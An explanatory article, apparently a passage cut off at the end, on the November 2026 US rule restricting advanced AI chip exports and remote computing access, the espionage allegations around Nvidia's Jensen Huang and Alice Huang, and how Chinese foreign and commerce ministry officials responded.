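# China's warnings against new US chip export controls after the Jensen Huang allegations, November 2026

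## Background: US chip controls and the allegations about Jensen Huang

In November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips, and China threatened to retaliate. Such controls forbid sending listed goods or technology to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips in dispute, which are used to train and run large AI models. The two governments had been arguing over such chips for four years. Then, in the autumn, a series of press reports alleged that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with Alice Huang, a Chinese business executive to whom he is not related. The reports said US intelligence believes she worked for a Chinese spy agency.

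After the reports, members of Congress and the US Commerce Department moved to tighten the controls. On 16 November the department issued an interim final rule, which is open to public comment only after publication. The rule covers both chip shipments and the rental of chips over a network. Beijing, which rejects the spy allegation, threatened countermeasures two days before President Donald Trump's talks with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

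### Licences and the controls since 2022

An export licence is permission for a particular sale. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency within the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods and the destinations for which each one needs a licence. Before shipping, the seller applies, naming the product, the buyer and the intended use. The bureau consults other departments, then approves the application, sometimes with conditions, or refuses it. Applications reviewed under a "presumption of denial" nearly always fail, while those given "case-by-case review" have a real chance. Washington can therefore open or close a trade by changing the standard of review, without changing the list.

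The rules also apply to goods after they leave the United States. A company in Malaysia that resells a controlled American chip to China needs a US licence, just as a seller in California would. The same requirement applies to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters here because a Taiwanese manufacturer makes Nvidia's chips. Beijing calls US rules that bind companies and transactions outside the United States "long-arm jurisdiction".

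The major US restrictions on AI chips began in October 2022. They were meant to limit Beijing's access to computing technology with possible military and national-security uses, according to *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China*, a Newsweek timeline (Mollman, 2026). The chips that train a chatbot can also help design weapons or sort surveillance footage. Training a leading model takes many thousands of these chips, and Chinese factories cannot yet make comparable ones in similar numbers.

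The first rule required a licence only for chips that reached two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's best chips reached both, so the company sold Chinese customers versions with a slower data link. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department dropped the data-link threshold, so those versions needed a licence too. Nvidia then released another weaker chip, the H20.

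The 2023 rule also required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips would be located. A Chinese firm could not avoid the controls by ordering through a Singapore subsidiary, for example. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department issued guidance on Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries.

Trump both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 his administration required licences even for the H20, but it relented that summer. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in exchange for a 25% cut for the US government. ABC News' *Timeline of the stunning fall of powerful Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) dates the announcement to 8 December. The following month the US Commerce Department moved applications for such chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Mollman writes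 that Trump also considered allowing sales of the more advanced Blackwell line but backed away.

Jensen Huang had lobbied for this loosening. He argued that American companies selling in China keep the country dependent on American technology and make it harder for Huawei, their main Chinese rival, to replace them. If American companies were shut out, he said, Chinese companies would adopt domestic alternatives. A story about his private life became a story about export policy because he was the best-known advocate of selling more chips to China and the president listened to him.

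### How a Chinese company could rent what it could not buy

The controls governed where a chip went and who received it, but placed far fewer limits on who used it. Before the November rule, a Chinese company could lawfully use chips through remote access, which means using them over a network without owning or importing them, for example by renting computing time in a data centre abroad.

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre operator with no Chinese parent could buy Nvidia's best chips and install them in Malaysia without a US export licence. A Chinese company could then rent computing time on them. Its engineers in China would send code and training data over the network and receive the finished model as a file. No controlled chip would go to China or to a Chinese-owned buyer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had for years treated computing time as a service, not as an export of the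 machine that supplies it. In May 2025 the bureau warned providers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer was training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but the warning did not cover ordinary commercial work.

Diversion means illegally moving controlled chips to a buyer or country barred from receiving them, usually through a third country.

Megaspeed, the Singapore-based data-centre company that reporters have linked to Alice Huang, comes up in connection with both chip renting and smuggling. Some of the Nvidia chips it acquired went to data centres in South-east Asia that serve Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba, according to *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Straits Times. Investigators suspect that smugglers took others to China.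 If Megaspeed was free to buy the chips, the rules then allowed this kind of renting, whereas smuggling them to China would be a crime. Much of the argument over the November rule depends on this distinction.

### From the first reports to the reinstatement

Alice Huang became managing director of Megaspeed in March 2023, the month the company took that name, according to corporate records that Mollman cites from the Wall Street Journal. She resigned as a director by November of that year. The Journal reported that she kept acting as a leader of the company and introduced herself to a business partner as its chief executive as late as August 2025. Megaspeed says she officially left on 30 August 2025. During part of that time, a sister company in Malaysia was buying equipment containing Nvidia chips and technology. It bought at least $4.8 billion worth between June 2024 and February 2026,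 according to trade records that the New York Times examined.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024 on suspicion that it was helping China get restricted Nvidia technology. An official who visited one of its Malaysian data centres saw Nvidia equipment still in boxes, which raised the question of whether anyone was installing it. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contacted the investigators and said that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had given permission. Some investigators were uneasy because they had not ruled out Nvidia as a subject of the case. Kessler later told officials to keep handling it "strictly by the book". The Justice Department then asked the Commerce Department to pause its work. Mollman relays this entire account from the New York Times.

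*How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang got entangled in a China chip and spy* (2026), a Reuters timeline on BNN Bloomberg, dates the first public link between the two Huangs to October 2025. The New York Times reported that month that people had seen the pair socialising and that federal investigators were looking at Megaspeed. It did not yet report any suspicion of espionage.

ABC News, citing a US official and other unnamed sources, reports that Trump had already been told of the suspicion about Jensen Huang twice. He was first briefed in autumn 2025 and took no action. Secretary of State Marco Rubio raised it again aboard Air Force One on 12 May 2026, shortly before Huang joined the president's state visit to China. Between the two briefings, Trump approved the H200 sales and appointed Huang to his council of science advisers. The sequence looks bad, but it does not show that any of these events caused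 another. Officials told the New York Times that Trump regarded Huang as a valuable ally and Nvidia as essential to the American economy and stock market. The administration did not give Huang a "defensive briefing", the customary warning to someone whom a foreign intelligence service may be targeting.

The New York Times made the spy allegation public on 29 October 2026. *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals* (Steele, 2026) begins its account of Jensen Huang's fall with that report. Trump first responded that the United States was looking "very closely" at the report, but he also called Huang brilliant and said he would probably keep him as an adviser, according to *Trump says US looking 'closely' at report Nvidia CEO is target* (The Straits Times, 2026).

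On 8 November Jensen Huang wrote to his employees. In the email, which the company published as Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, he admits that he was unfaithful to his wife and names no one. The same day Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation. The directors added that they had "no reason to believe" anyone had compromised national security or the company's secrets. They said this on the day the inquiry began, so it can only describe what they knew then and is not a finding of the investigation. Two days later the board's independent members hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to carry out the investigation.

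On 12 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over on an interim basis. The resignation followed a further New York Times report, of an affair with a subordinate at Nvidia, so it is weak evidence for or against the spying claim.

Huang was gone for eleven days, which matches the "11-day resignation" in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, a Fox Business timeline (Betz, 2026). Harvey Jones, the chair of the board, had said that it "does not intend" to bring him back, but Nolan (2026) notes in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that the reversal came only days later. On 22 November Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and on 23 November Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate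 him in all three posts. The US Commerce Department issued the November rule during his absence, while Nvidia was under an interim chief.

The board gave two grounds for reinstating Jensen Huang. Its talks with him had satisfied it that he was candid and able to lead, and "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump said that the government had no evidence that Jensen Huang had broken the law and that the attorney general had confirmed this, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). These assurances do not clear Alice Huang or Megaspeed, and in the same statement Trump urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its compliance with export controls. The directors were still investigating the alleged intelligence effort when they reinstated Jensen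 Huang, and by the start of December he was also facing questions from Congress.

### Admissions, allegations and gaps in the evidence

Jensen Huang has publicly admitted only infidelity, and he has not named Alice Huang in public. The New York Times reports that he privately told Nvidia's board he had been intimate with a business executive who US intelligence had determined was working for Chinese intelligence. According to the newspaper, he had earlier described his relationship with Alice Huang as normal dealings with a customer. He has not admitted leaking secrets or taking part in smuggling.

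The public knows what US intelligence believes only through unnamed officials and others who have described its reports to journalists, and their claims differ in strength. The most limited claim, reported by The Straits Times, is that Alice Huang was in touch with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, its main spy agency, from the spring of 2025 until the autumn of 2026. A stronger claim, in Mollman's account of the New York Times reporting, is that the ministry had recruited her to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang, allegedly to learn about American AI chips and potentially to get Nvidia to push harder for Chinese access to them. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI and Spy Scandal* (2026), an AFP timeline, goes further and says US officials had concluded she was funnelling information to Beijing.

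According to the same New York Times sources, the agencies also have evidence that her business partner, Kang Wei, worked with the ministry, and that both played a role in a network of South-east Asian companies that officials have linked to possible chip smuggling. The evidence about the network includes shipping records, which are the only part of the case that outsiders could in principle check. The rest is classified, and US officials are still trying to establish how far any work for Chinese intelligence went and how long it lasted. Alice Huang and Kang did not respond to the newspaper's requests for comment, and China denies the espionage allegations.

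No public evidence shows that Jensen Huang knew of any intelligence role or knowingly acted for China. According to CNA's *Trump says Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told him he did not know* (2026), Trump said on 9 November that Huang told him he had no idea the woman was a spy. This is Huang's own account, relayed by Trump, but nothing public contradicts it. Public evidence also does not show what information, if any, passed from Huang to the woman and on to Beijing.

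There is also no public evidence that she changed his views on chip policy. Jensen Huang told the Financial Times in May 2023 that the controls could do enormous damage to American technology companies, and their earliest reported meeting was in early 2024. It remains unclear when they first met, so the dates cannot rule out her influence. But Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to want the Chinese market, and its shareholders would have wanted him to oppose the controls anyway, so his lobbying record does little to show whether there was a Chinese operation.

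## What Chinese officials said and the case they made

Two Chinese ministries commented. The foreign ministry holds a briefing on most weekdays, where a spokesperson takes questions from Chinese and foreign reporters. Guo Jiakun and Mao Ning shared the job in these weeks. The commerce ministry, which runs China's own export controls and trade retaliation, also holds briefings, but it often publishes a written answer from an unnamed spokesperson instead. Both ministries reuse stock phrases for years. A reader new to these phrases can easily mistake a routine complaint for a threat, so it matters what the reporter had asked and which words were new.

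### The first denials, 30 October to 10 November

Beijing first rejected the spy allegation on 30 October, the day after the New York Times published it. Guo told reporters that the article rested on "groundless speculation" and was an attempt to smear China, according to *China Rejects Claims of Spying on Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), an AFP report in the Deccan Chronicle. The English version of his remarks in Global Times' *China dismisses NYT report* (2026) is nearly the same, with the phrases "groundless" and "nothing but a smear against China". Global Times belongs to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. Guo did not mention chips or export controls in either version.

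On 3 November Mao took a question unrelated to spying, about a Financial Times report that Nvidia was requiring some data-centre partners to provide at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. This would limit how much computing power Chinese firms could rent. Mao replied that she did not know the details and that all parties should cooperate on fair, transparent and non-discriminatory terms, according to National Business Daily's *Foreign ministry responds to reports on Nvidia's 51% requirement* (2026). Her answer was mild given that the limit was bad news for Chinese AI companies, but it came from a private company, so she had no US government action to criticise.

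The spy allegation came up again on 9 November, the day after Jensen Huang admitted infidelity and Nvidia's board opened its investigation. *Chinese foreign ministry responds on the woman in the Jensen Huang affair* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that journalists asked Guo whether the affair would affect the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and whether the ministry was denying that the woman worked for Chinese intelligence. Guo replied that the "so-called Chinese spy allegation is groundless" and a smear, according to Xinhua's *China rejects spy allegation linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). In Chinese he used an idiom that literally means catching at wind and clutching at shadows. The Associated Press report, which AsiaOne ran as *China dismisses a spy plot claim involving Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), also cited the New York Times account that US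 intelligence had determined the woman was gathering information for Beijing. Neither government published evidence.

The next day AFP asked Guo whether Alice Huang, whose Chinese name is Huang Le, worked for Chinese intelligence, and whether Xi would discuss the matter with Trump. Guo replied that the two sides were in touch about the presidents' meetings that year, and that the ministry had stated its position on "Chinese spy" talk many times (Meng, 2026, *Foreign media ask whether Huang Le worked for Chinese intelligence*). When a reporter asked him to confirm that Alice Huang is a Chinese national and to say where she was, he repeated that the allegation was unsubstantiated, according to the Global Times article *US lawmakers' China chip push over Nvidia CEO's personal controversy* (Deng, 2026).

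Guo called the allegation groundless, which implies that it is false. But in these replies he did not say that Alice Huang had never worked for the Ministry of State Security, and he offered no verifiable facts about her. Governments seldom discuss individual intelligence cases, whether or not the claims are true, so his reticence does not count against him, but the denials add almost nothing to the evidence on either side.

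### 12 November: the spy story as an excuse for controls

On 12 November Mao linked the spy allegation to export controls. A BBC reporter had asked whether China was worried that the "NVIDIA spy scandal" would affect relations before the expected summit, and how China would react if the scandal led the United States to restrict technology exports further.

The foreign ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, has Mao's full reply. She referred back to the ministry's earlier denials, said that China's progress in science and technology "relies on independent innovation and open cooperation", and told the United States to "stop fabricating the 'Chinese spy' narratives as a pretext for imposing technology restrictions". She was otherwise conciliatory, saying that the two governments were in close contact about the presidents'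 meetings and that China was ready to work with the US side to carry out their "important common understandings". That is the official English term for what Beijing calls the leaders' consensus, meaning whatever Xi and Trump agreed when they met.

Chinese audiences heard a stronger accusation from Mao than foreign reporters found in the official English translation. The English transcript has "technology restrictions", but National Business Daily's *The US should stop inventing a so-called spy narrative* (2026) quotes Mao as saying *keji fengsuo*, a technology blockade. The ministry also uses *fengsuo* for the American embargo on Cuba.

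Guo had already called the allegation a smear. Mao added that Americans were making up a spy story because they wanted new controls. She did not say what China would do if they got them.

At the same briefing, a reporter asked about Northwestern Polytechnical University, a Chinese institution known for military research, which had reportedly bought several of Nvidia's H200 chips despite the US controls. Mao said she was not aware of the case. She added that China firmly opposed the "overstretching of the concept of national security", the use of "discriminatory lists" and the suppression of Chinese institutions, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) had made the "overstretching" complaint in almost the same words in September 2025, when the US Commerce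 Department added Chinese companies to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

### 13 November: a "warning" without a threat

Mao's reply the following day got far more attention abroad. CBS News' *China warns against new U.S. export controls on chips*, produced with AFP, reported that China had warned the United States against additional semiconductor controls "in the wake of" the Nvidia scandal. Euronews carried the same message in its headline, *China warns US over chip curbs amid Nvidia row* (2026). Readers could reasonably have concluded that Beijing was responding to the scandal and threatening some consequence.

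In *Foreign ministry: China consistently opposes the abuse of export controls*, the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost recorded two questions from a Bloomberg reporter. The first was about a Bloomberg report that Nvidia chips had turned up in a Shanghai data centre. The second was about efforts by US lawmakers and the US Commerce Department to stop Chinese companies from obtaining American computing power abroad. The reporter asked whether China thought these restrictions violated the trade truce, the late-2025 arrangement that paused tariffs and export restrictions, and how it would respond with the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen about to begin. The reporter did not mention Jensen Huang, Alice Huang or spying in either question.

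Mao said she knew nothing about the chips in Shanghai. On the curbs, she said that China had always opposed the abuse of export controls, which disrupts global supply chains and serves nobody's interests. She added that China and the United States should carry out their leaders' consensus together and keep economic relations steady. She said nothing more, not even the routine phrase about taking "necessary measures".

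She also did not answer the reporter's question about whether the American plans breached the truce, and talked about the leaders' consensus instead. The most likely reason is that Xi was due to host Trump a few days later. If she had said yes, Beijing would have been accusing Trump of breaking a deal just before the visit, over measures that Washington had not yet adopted. Saying no would have given up an argument that China might want later.

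Bloomberg's reporter raised the spy allegation separately at the same briefing, citing a CNN report that US intelligence agencies were still trying to understand Alice Huang's relationship with the Chinese government. Several of CNN's sources had said that the intelligence did not prove she was acting as a spy, and that the description of her as one was "over-torqued", meaning exaggerated. This helped the case of the ministry, which had spent two weeks calling the allegation baseless. But Mao replied only that the ministry had made its position clear, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on November 13, 2026*. Perhaps she did not want to discuss the strength of the American evidence.

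"Warning" loosely describes her answer about chips. She was objecting in public to measures that the United States had not yet taken, and a day earlier she had herself connected the spy story to export controls, as American lawmakers were also doing. But a warning usually comes with a consequence, and she gave none. Beijing had also made this objection before. In July, more than three months before the spy allegation became public, members of Congress moved to put three China-related export measures into the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected that such curbs threatened global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

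### 17 November: from "necessary measures" to countermeasures

Chinese officials changed their language after the US Commerce Department issued the November rule on 16 November. The rule requires data centres anywhere in the world to get a US licence before they supply large volumes of advanced computing power to companies based in China and several other countries, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

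Guo answered first, at the foreign ministry's briefing on the afternoon of 17 November. A reporter had asked about another part of the rule, which requires licences for shipping advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil because the chips might be diverted to China. Guo said the United States had "wantonly interfered" with normal trade and scientific cooperation between China and other countries, and had unjustifiably suppressed China's high-tech industries. He called this "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He also said it ran counter to the understandings between the two sides.

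Guo ended by promising that China would take steps to protect its rights. Xinhua's article translates his phrase, *biyao cuoshi*, as "necessary measures" in one place and "necessary steps" in another. The phrase appears in the Chinese text in TMTPost's *Foreign ministry criticises US economic coercion*.

The phrase "necessary measures" commits China to very little. It could mean retaliation, but it could equally mean a diplomatic protest or help for the companies affected. Guo had used it in March 2025, after the United States blacklisted dozens of Chinese entities, as Ma Ziqian (2025) reported in *China vows to take necessary steps to safeguard Chinese companies*.

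At about half past eight that evening the commerce ministry published its own written answer, and this one did threaten countermeasures. The ministry said China would take them to defend its sovereignty, security and development interests if Washington insisted on going its own way. National Business Daily's *Commerce ministry spokesperson on US measures restricting remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carries the full text. The ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in normal business between Chinese companies and those of other countries. It said American conduct departed from the leaders' consensus, broke market rules and damaged the global semiconductor supply chain. It expressed strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition, but hoped the United States would meet China halfway and return to settling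 differences through consultation.

The Chinese term for countermeasures, *fanzhi cuoshi*, is narrower than "necessary measures" because it means retaliation against whoever acted first. It also matters which ministry is speaking, because the foreign ministry can protest, but the commerce ministry decides which Chinese goods need an export licence and who gets one.

The ministry's threat was conditional on the United States persisting, but the ministry did not explain what would count as persisting. The United States had already issued the rule, so leaving it in place might qualify. The ministry also named no measure, target or deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, took the ministry to mean that China would respond if the United States enforced the curbs. That reading is sensible, but the ministry had not committed to it, so it could retaliate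 soon, later or not at all without contradicting itself.

The commerce ministry's position had shifted considerably since June, when it responded to an earlier tightening. On 4 June its spokesperson, He Yongqian, took a question about the US Commerce Department closing what it regarded as chip loopholes, apparently through its May guidance on Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries. The spokesperson said that the United States had kept abusing export controls in the name of national security and had seriously harmed Chinese companies, the trading order and the semiconductor supply chain. China had "consistently" opposed this and urged Washington to correct its mistakes quickly and end its discriminatory measures. The answer went no further, according to Xinhua reporters Huang Taoming and Xie Xiyao (2026) in *Commerce ministry responds on US move to close chip "loopholes"*.

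Much of the November text repeats the ministry's June complaints about the abuse of controls, the appeal to national security and the damage to supply chains. The ministry newly complained that the US was interfering between Chinese companies and those of third countries, and that Washington had departed from the leaders' consensus. It also invoked national sovereignty and security, where in June it had defended the rights of Chinese companies, and added the threat.

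The ministry's request became gentler. In June it "urged" the United States to correct its mistakes, but in November it "hoped" for a return to consultation. Combined with the harder threat, this suggests that the ministry wanted to bargain over the rule rather than start an immediate fight. That would have made sense, since the presidents were due to meet two days later.

| Date in 2026 | Who spoke | Subject of the question | What China threatened |
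|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | He Yongqian, commerce ministry | US move against chip "loopholes" | Nothing |
| 30 October to 10 November | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | The spy allegation | Nothing |
| 12 November | Mao Ning, foreign ministry | The spy allegation and possible new controls | Nothing |
| 13 November | Mao Ning, foreign ministry | Pending curbs and the trade truce | Nothing |
| 17 November, afternoon | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | The November rule | "Necessary measures" |
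| 17 November, evening | Commerce ministry, in writing | The November rule | Countermeasures if Washington persists |
| 3 December | Mao Ning, foreign ministry | Reports of Jensen Huang's testimony | Nothing |
| 4 December | Guo Jiakun, foreign ministry | A United Nations resolution | Nothing |

Neither ministry mentioned the spy allegation when it condemned the rule on 17 November. Mao had called the story a pretext for controls five days earlier, but the ministries' objections to the rule and the threat of countermeasures did not depend on the allegation.

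### December: the "technological iron curtain"

Jensen Huang faced questions in Congress in early December. On 3 December a reporter in Beijing asked Mao about US lawmakers' claim that Huang had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had been shipped to China. Mao said she was not familiar with the details and that China's position on US chip controls had not changed, according to Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia's Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026).

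The next day, Guo spoke of a "technological iron curtain". News sites took this as a fresh warning about chips, as in Dunya News' *Beijing warns against tech 'iron curtain' of export controls* (2026). *Beijing Warns US Chip Curbs Are Building a 'Technological Iron Curtain'* (Faisal, 2026), on the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, correctly noted that Guo spoke hours after Jensen Huang told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. But Guo was answering a reporter in Beijing who had asked about something else.

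A reporter asked Guo about a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, which the United Nations General Assembly had just adopted for the fourth time. *Promoting peaceful use of technology and international cooperation is what people want*, by Zhu Ruomeng and Huang Huixin (2026) of the state broadcaster CCTV, records the exchange. The same question appears in Sputnik's *Abusing export controls and building a "technological iron curtain" is unpopular* (2026). Guo welcomed the resolution. He said that the technology gap between rich and poor countries was widening as AI advanced, and that the resolution called for an end to undue restrictions. He said the large vote in favour showed that people everywhere wanted cooperation, and that it was unpopular to abuse export controls, pile restrictions on other countries and build a "technological iron curtain".

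Guo did not name the United States, Nvidia or the November rule, though everyone in the room would have known which country he meant. His remark is part of a diplomatic campaign that began long before the scandal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes that China has often argued at the General Assembly that export controls infringe on the right of states, particularly developing ones, to benefit from scientific cooperation.

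In a Newsweek interview published on 30 September, a month before the New York Times report, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had already urged the United States to cooperate on AI and not draw an "iron curtain" around it. According to ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026), he said that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI during Xi's visit to the United States, had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and would hold another round of talks in November.

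### Beijing's argument and how well it holds up

No Chinese official set out the whole case against the new controls in one place, but the replies contain most of it. Global Times added arguments in two long articles, on 10 November and 3 December, which quoted four Chinese academics and analysts who all agreed with the government. Their comments are good evidence of the line state media took, but not independent evidence of what happened in Washington. The two ministries also claimed on 17 November that the rule contradicts what the presidents agreed. Whether it does depends on what that agreement covered.

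**The spy claim is unproven and serves as a pretext.** The American evidence is secret, and if CNN's sources are right, some people who know it do not think it proves the allegation. US politicians did not wait for proof. On 9 November, the day after Jensen Huang's admission, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks issued a joint statement that used the controversy to call for stronger action on chip exports. Lawmakers had been pushing bills for such action for months, so the scandal cannot have been their original reason.

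Global Times built on this. Chen Hong of East China Normal University told Deng that lawmakers were turning "an unresolved personal matter into political leverage". Shen Yi of Fudan University saw "McCarthyist logic" in the affair, a reference to the American anti-communist campaigns of the 1950s. He said it cast suspicion on technology executives because of their Chinese origin or ties to China. By December Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, was describing the congressional hearings as part of a "coordinated move" to get chip restrictions into the year-end defence bill.

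Beijing's argument weakens when it goes from calling the allegations "unproven" to calling them "fabricated". Trump had heard of the suspicion before he approved the H200 sales, according to ABC News. A government that had invented a spy to justify tighter controls is unlikely to have kept quiet about her for a year while loosening them. The age of the bills also weakens Beijing's case, because any good reasons Congress had for them in July would still hold if the spy story proved false. Beijing would have a stronger case if it claimed only that the scandal gave the bills a push that the evidence against Alice Huang did not justify.

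**Washington stretches national security too far.** The remote-access part of the rule covers customers based on where they are headquartered, so a Chinese retailer that rents a large amount of computing power to train a shopping assistant needs the same kind of approval as a company working on missiles. Chinese officials could have strengthened this point by citing the H200 deal, because it is hard to see how a 25% cut for Washington makes a danger to national security acceptable. They did not do so in the replies described here, perhaps because China did not want to endanger H200 sales.

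The usual American answer is that the same chips serve both purposes. A data-centre operator can see how much computing a customer uses, but often not what the resulting model is for. It can check where a customer is headquartered much more easily than what the customer intends, so a rule based on headquarters is crude but not irrational. When a reporter raised Northwestern Polytechnical University as a concrete case of the military worry, Mao answered with a general complaint about discrimination, which did not help China's case.

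**Beijing argues that the United States has no right to police trade between China and third countries.** Suppose a Malaysian company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents part of it to a Chinese company. The machines stay there, and both governments allow the deal. Under the November rule, the Malaysian company still needs permission from Washington if the amount of computing is large enough. This is what Guo meant by long-arm jurisdiction, and of Beijing's arguments it fits the new rule most closely.

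Washington can reply that the chips embody American technology, that a seller may attach conditions to what it sells, and that buyers who dislike the conditions can look elsewhere. China has also claimed this kind of power, so it does not apply its principle consistently. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced rare-earth rules that reached foreign companies trading outside China, though the trade truce later put them on hold. Even so, the Malaysian operator may have bought its chips lawfully and now faces a condition that did not exist when it paid for them. This is the hardest of Beijing's complaints to dismiss, and it does not depend on any view about Alice Huang.

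**Export controls damage global supply chains.** This complaint is true to some extent. An AI server passes through several countries before it is used, so a licence requirement at one point can delay everyone further along. The rule's provision on five countries also affects buyers in Singapore or Brazil who have no Chinese customers.

The same is true of China's own controls. In December 2024 Beijing banned shipments of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. This was the first time it had restricted critical minerals in direct response to technology controls, according to *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. SIPRI describes China's use of export controls since 2020 as "retaliatory and coercive". A year after the minerals ban, the European Union Chamber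 of Commerce in China reported that China's controls had affected most of the companies it surveyed. The commerce ministry replied that it had approved all compliant applications for civilian use in good time, according to Global Times' *Chinese govt approves all compliant applications for civilian-use exports in timely manner* (2025). US officials could defend their own licensing in the same words, but Beijing would not accept that defence.

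Mao said on 12 November that China advances by its own innovation, and Global Times concluded that the controls would therefore fail. Chen Jing told the paper that further curbs were unlikely to derail China's progress and might speed up domestic innovation. He said American chipmakers would lose business in China, while customers elsewhere would look for other suppliers. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, added that the questioning of Jensen Huang amounted to a test of political loyalty that would frighten other American companies. Huang had been making a similar commercial argument to Washington for years, for his own reasons.

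Threatening countermeasures over the loss of rented computing power would be odd if China really did not need the chips. Mao's full phrase, "independent innovation and open cooperation", avoids the contradiction, since renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia is a form of open cooperation, but it also means that part of China's progress depends on access that Washington can restrict. Dunya News reports that the latest restrictions have slowed work on some Chinese AI models, and Chen conceded that tighter controls "may delay China's access to certain high-end chips". He meant this as a criticism, saying that the United States was going to great lengths "merely to buy itself some time". Many American supporters of the controls would agree that they want to buy time.

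## The American case for tighter controls

American supporters of tighter controls argue that as long as China depends on American chips for computing power, access to them limits what Chinese companies and the Chinese military can build. If those companies can rent the chips in Malaysia or buy them from smugglers, supporters say, the controls achieve little. They wanted Washington to close both routes, and some of the most prominent had called for this long before the allegations about Alice Huang.

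### Warren, Banks and the calls for action

Support for tighter chip controls crosses party lines. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, has worked on the issue with Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. In July 2025 they wrote to Jensen Huang before he travelled to China, asking him not to meet companies that worked with the Chinese military. They also backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling to China. Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025.

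By 11 November, senior members of both parties were pressing for tighter controls and arguing that the allegations about Huang had made the security concerns more serious, according to *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS. This argument can hold even if Huang never knowingly did anything wrong. The US government cannot watch every server, so it relies on sellers to identify their customers and refuse suspicious ones. If Chinese intelligence got close to Huang through a large Nvidia customer, as US officials reportedly believe, the government was relying on a seller that may have misjudged that customer.

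Warren and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, also criticised the administration in a letter of 11 November, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. They complained that officials had reportedly known of the concerns about Nvidia, Megaspeed and the suspected intelligence operation but "did not move to block" the flow of chips to Megaspeed. They asked the US Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House to preserve all their records on the reported operation and on exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China. They wanted written confirmation by 17 November and a briefing for Congress.

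The senators overstated their case when they wrote that Huang had "publicly acknowledged" a close relationship with a Megaspeed executive. His public email named nobody, and it was press reports that identified the executive.

*Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that other lawmakers wanted investigations of Nvidia and closer oversight of how the US Commerce Department handles export policy. The Banking Committee planned to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, in early December. On 19 November John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to appear with them, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott,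 was open to Kennedy's request. Press reports had described Bessent and Lutnick as disagreeing over chip exports.

Kennedy said he was not interested in speculation about personal relationships, only in what had happened at Nvidia and whether it affected national security. He then joked that adulterers should at least check that the other person is not a Chinese spy. In doing so, he treated an unproven allegation as fact, as Beijing accuses American politicians of doing.

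### The bills in Congress

In early December, supporters were trying to add several export measures to the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law than one that needs its own vote. On 3 December, Global Times, citing Reuters, named three proposals, none of which had become law.

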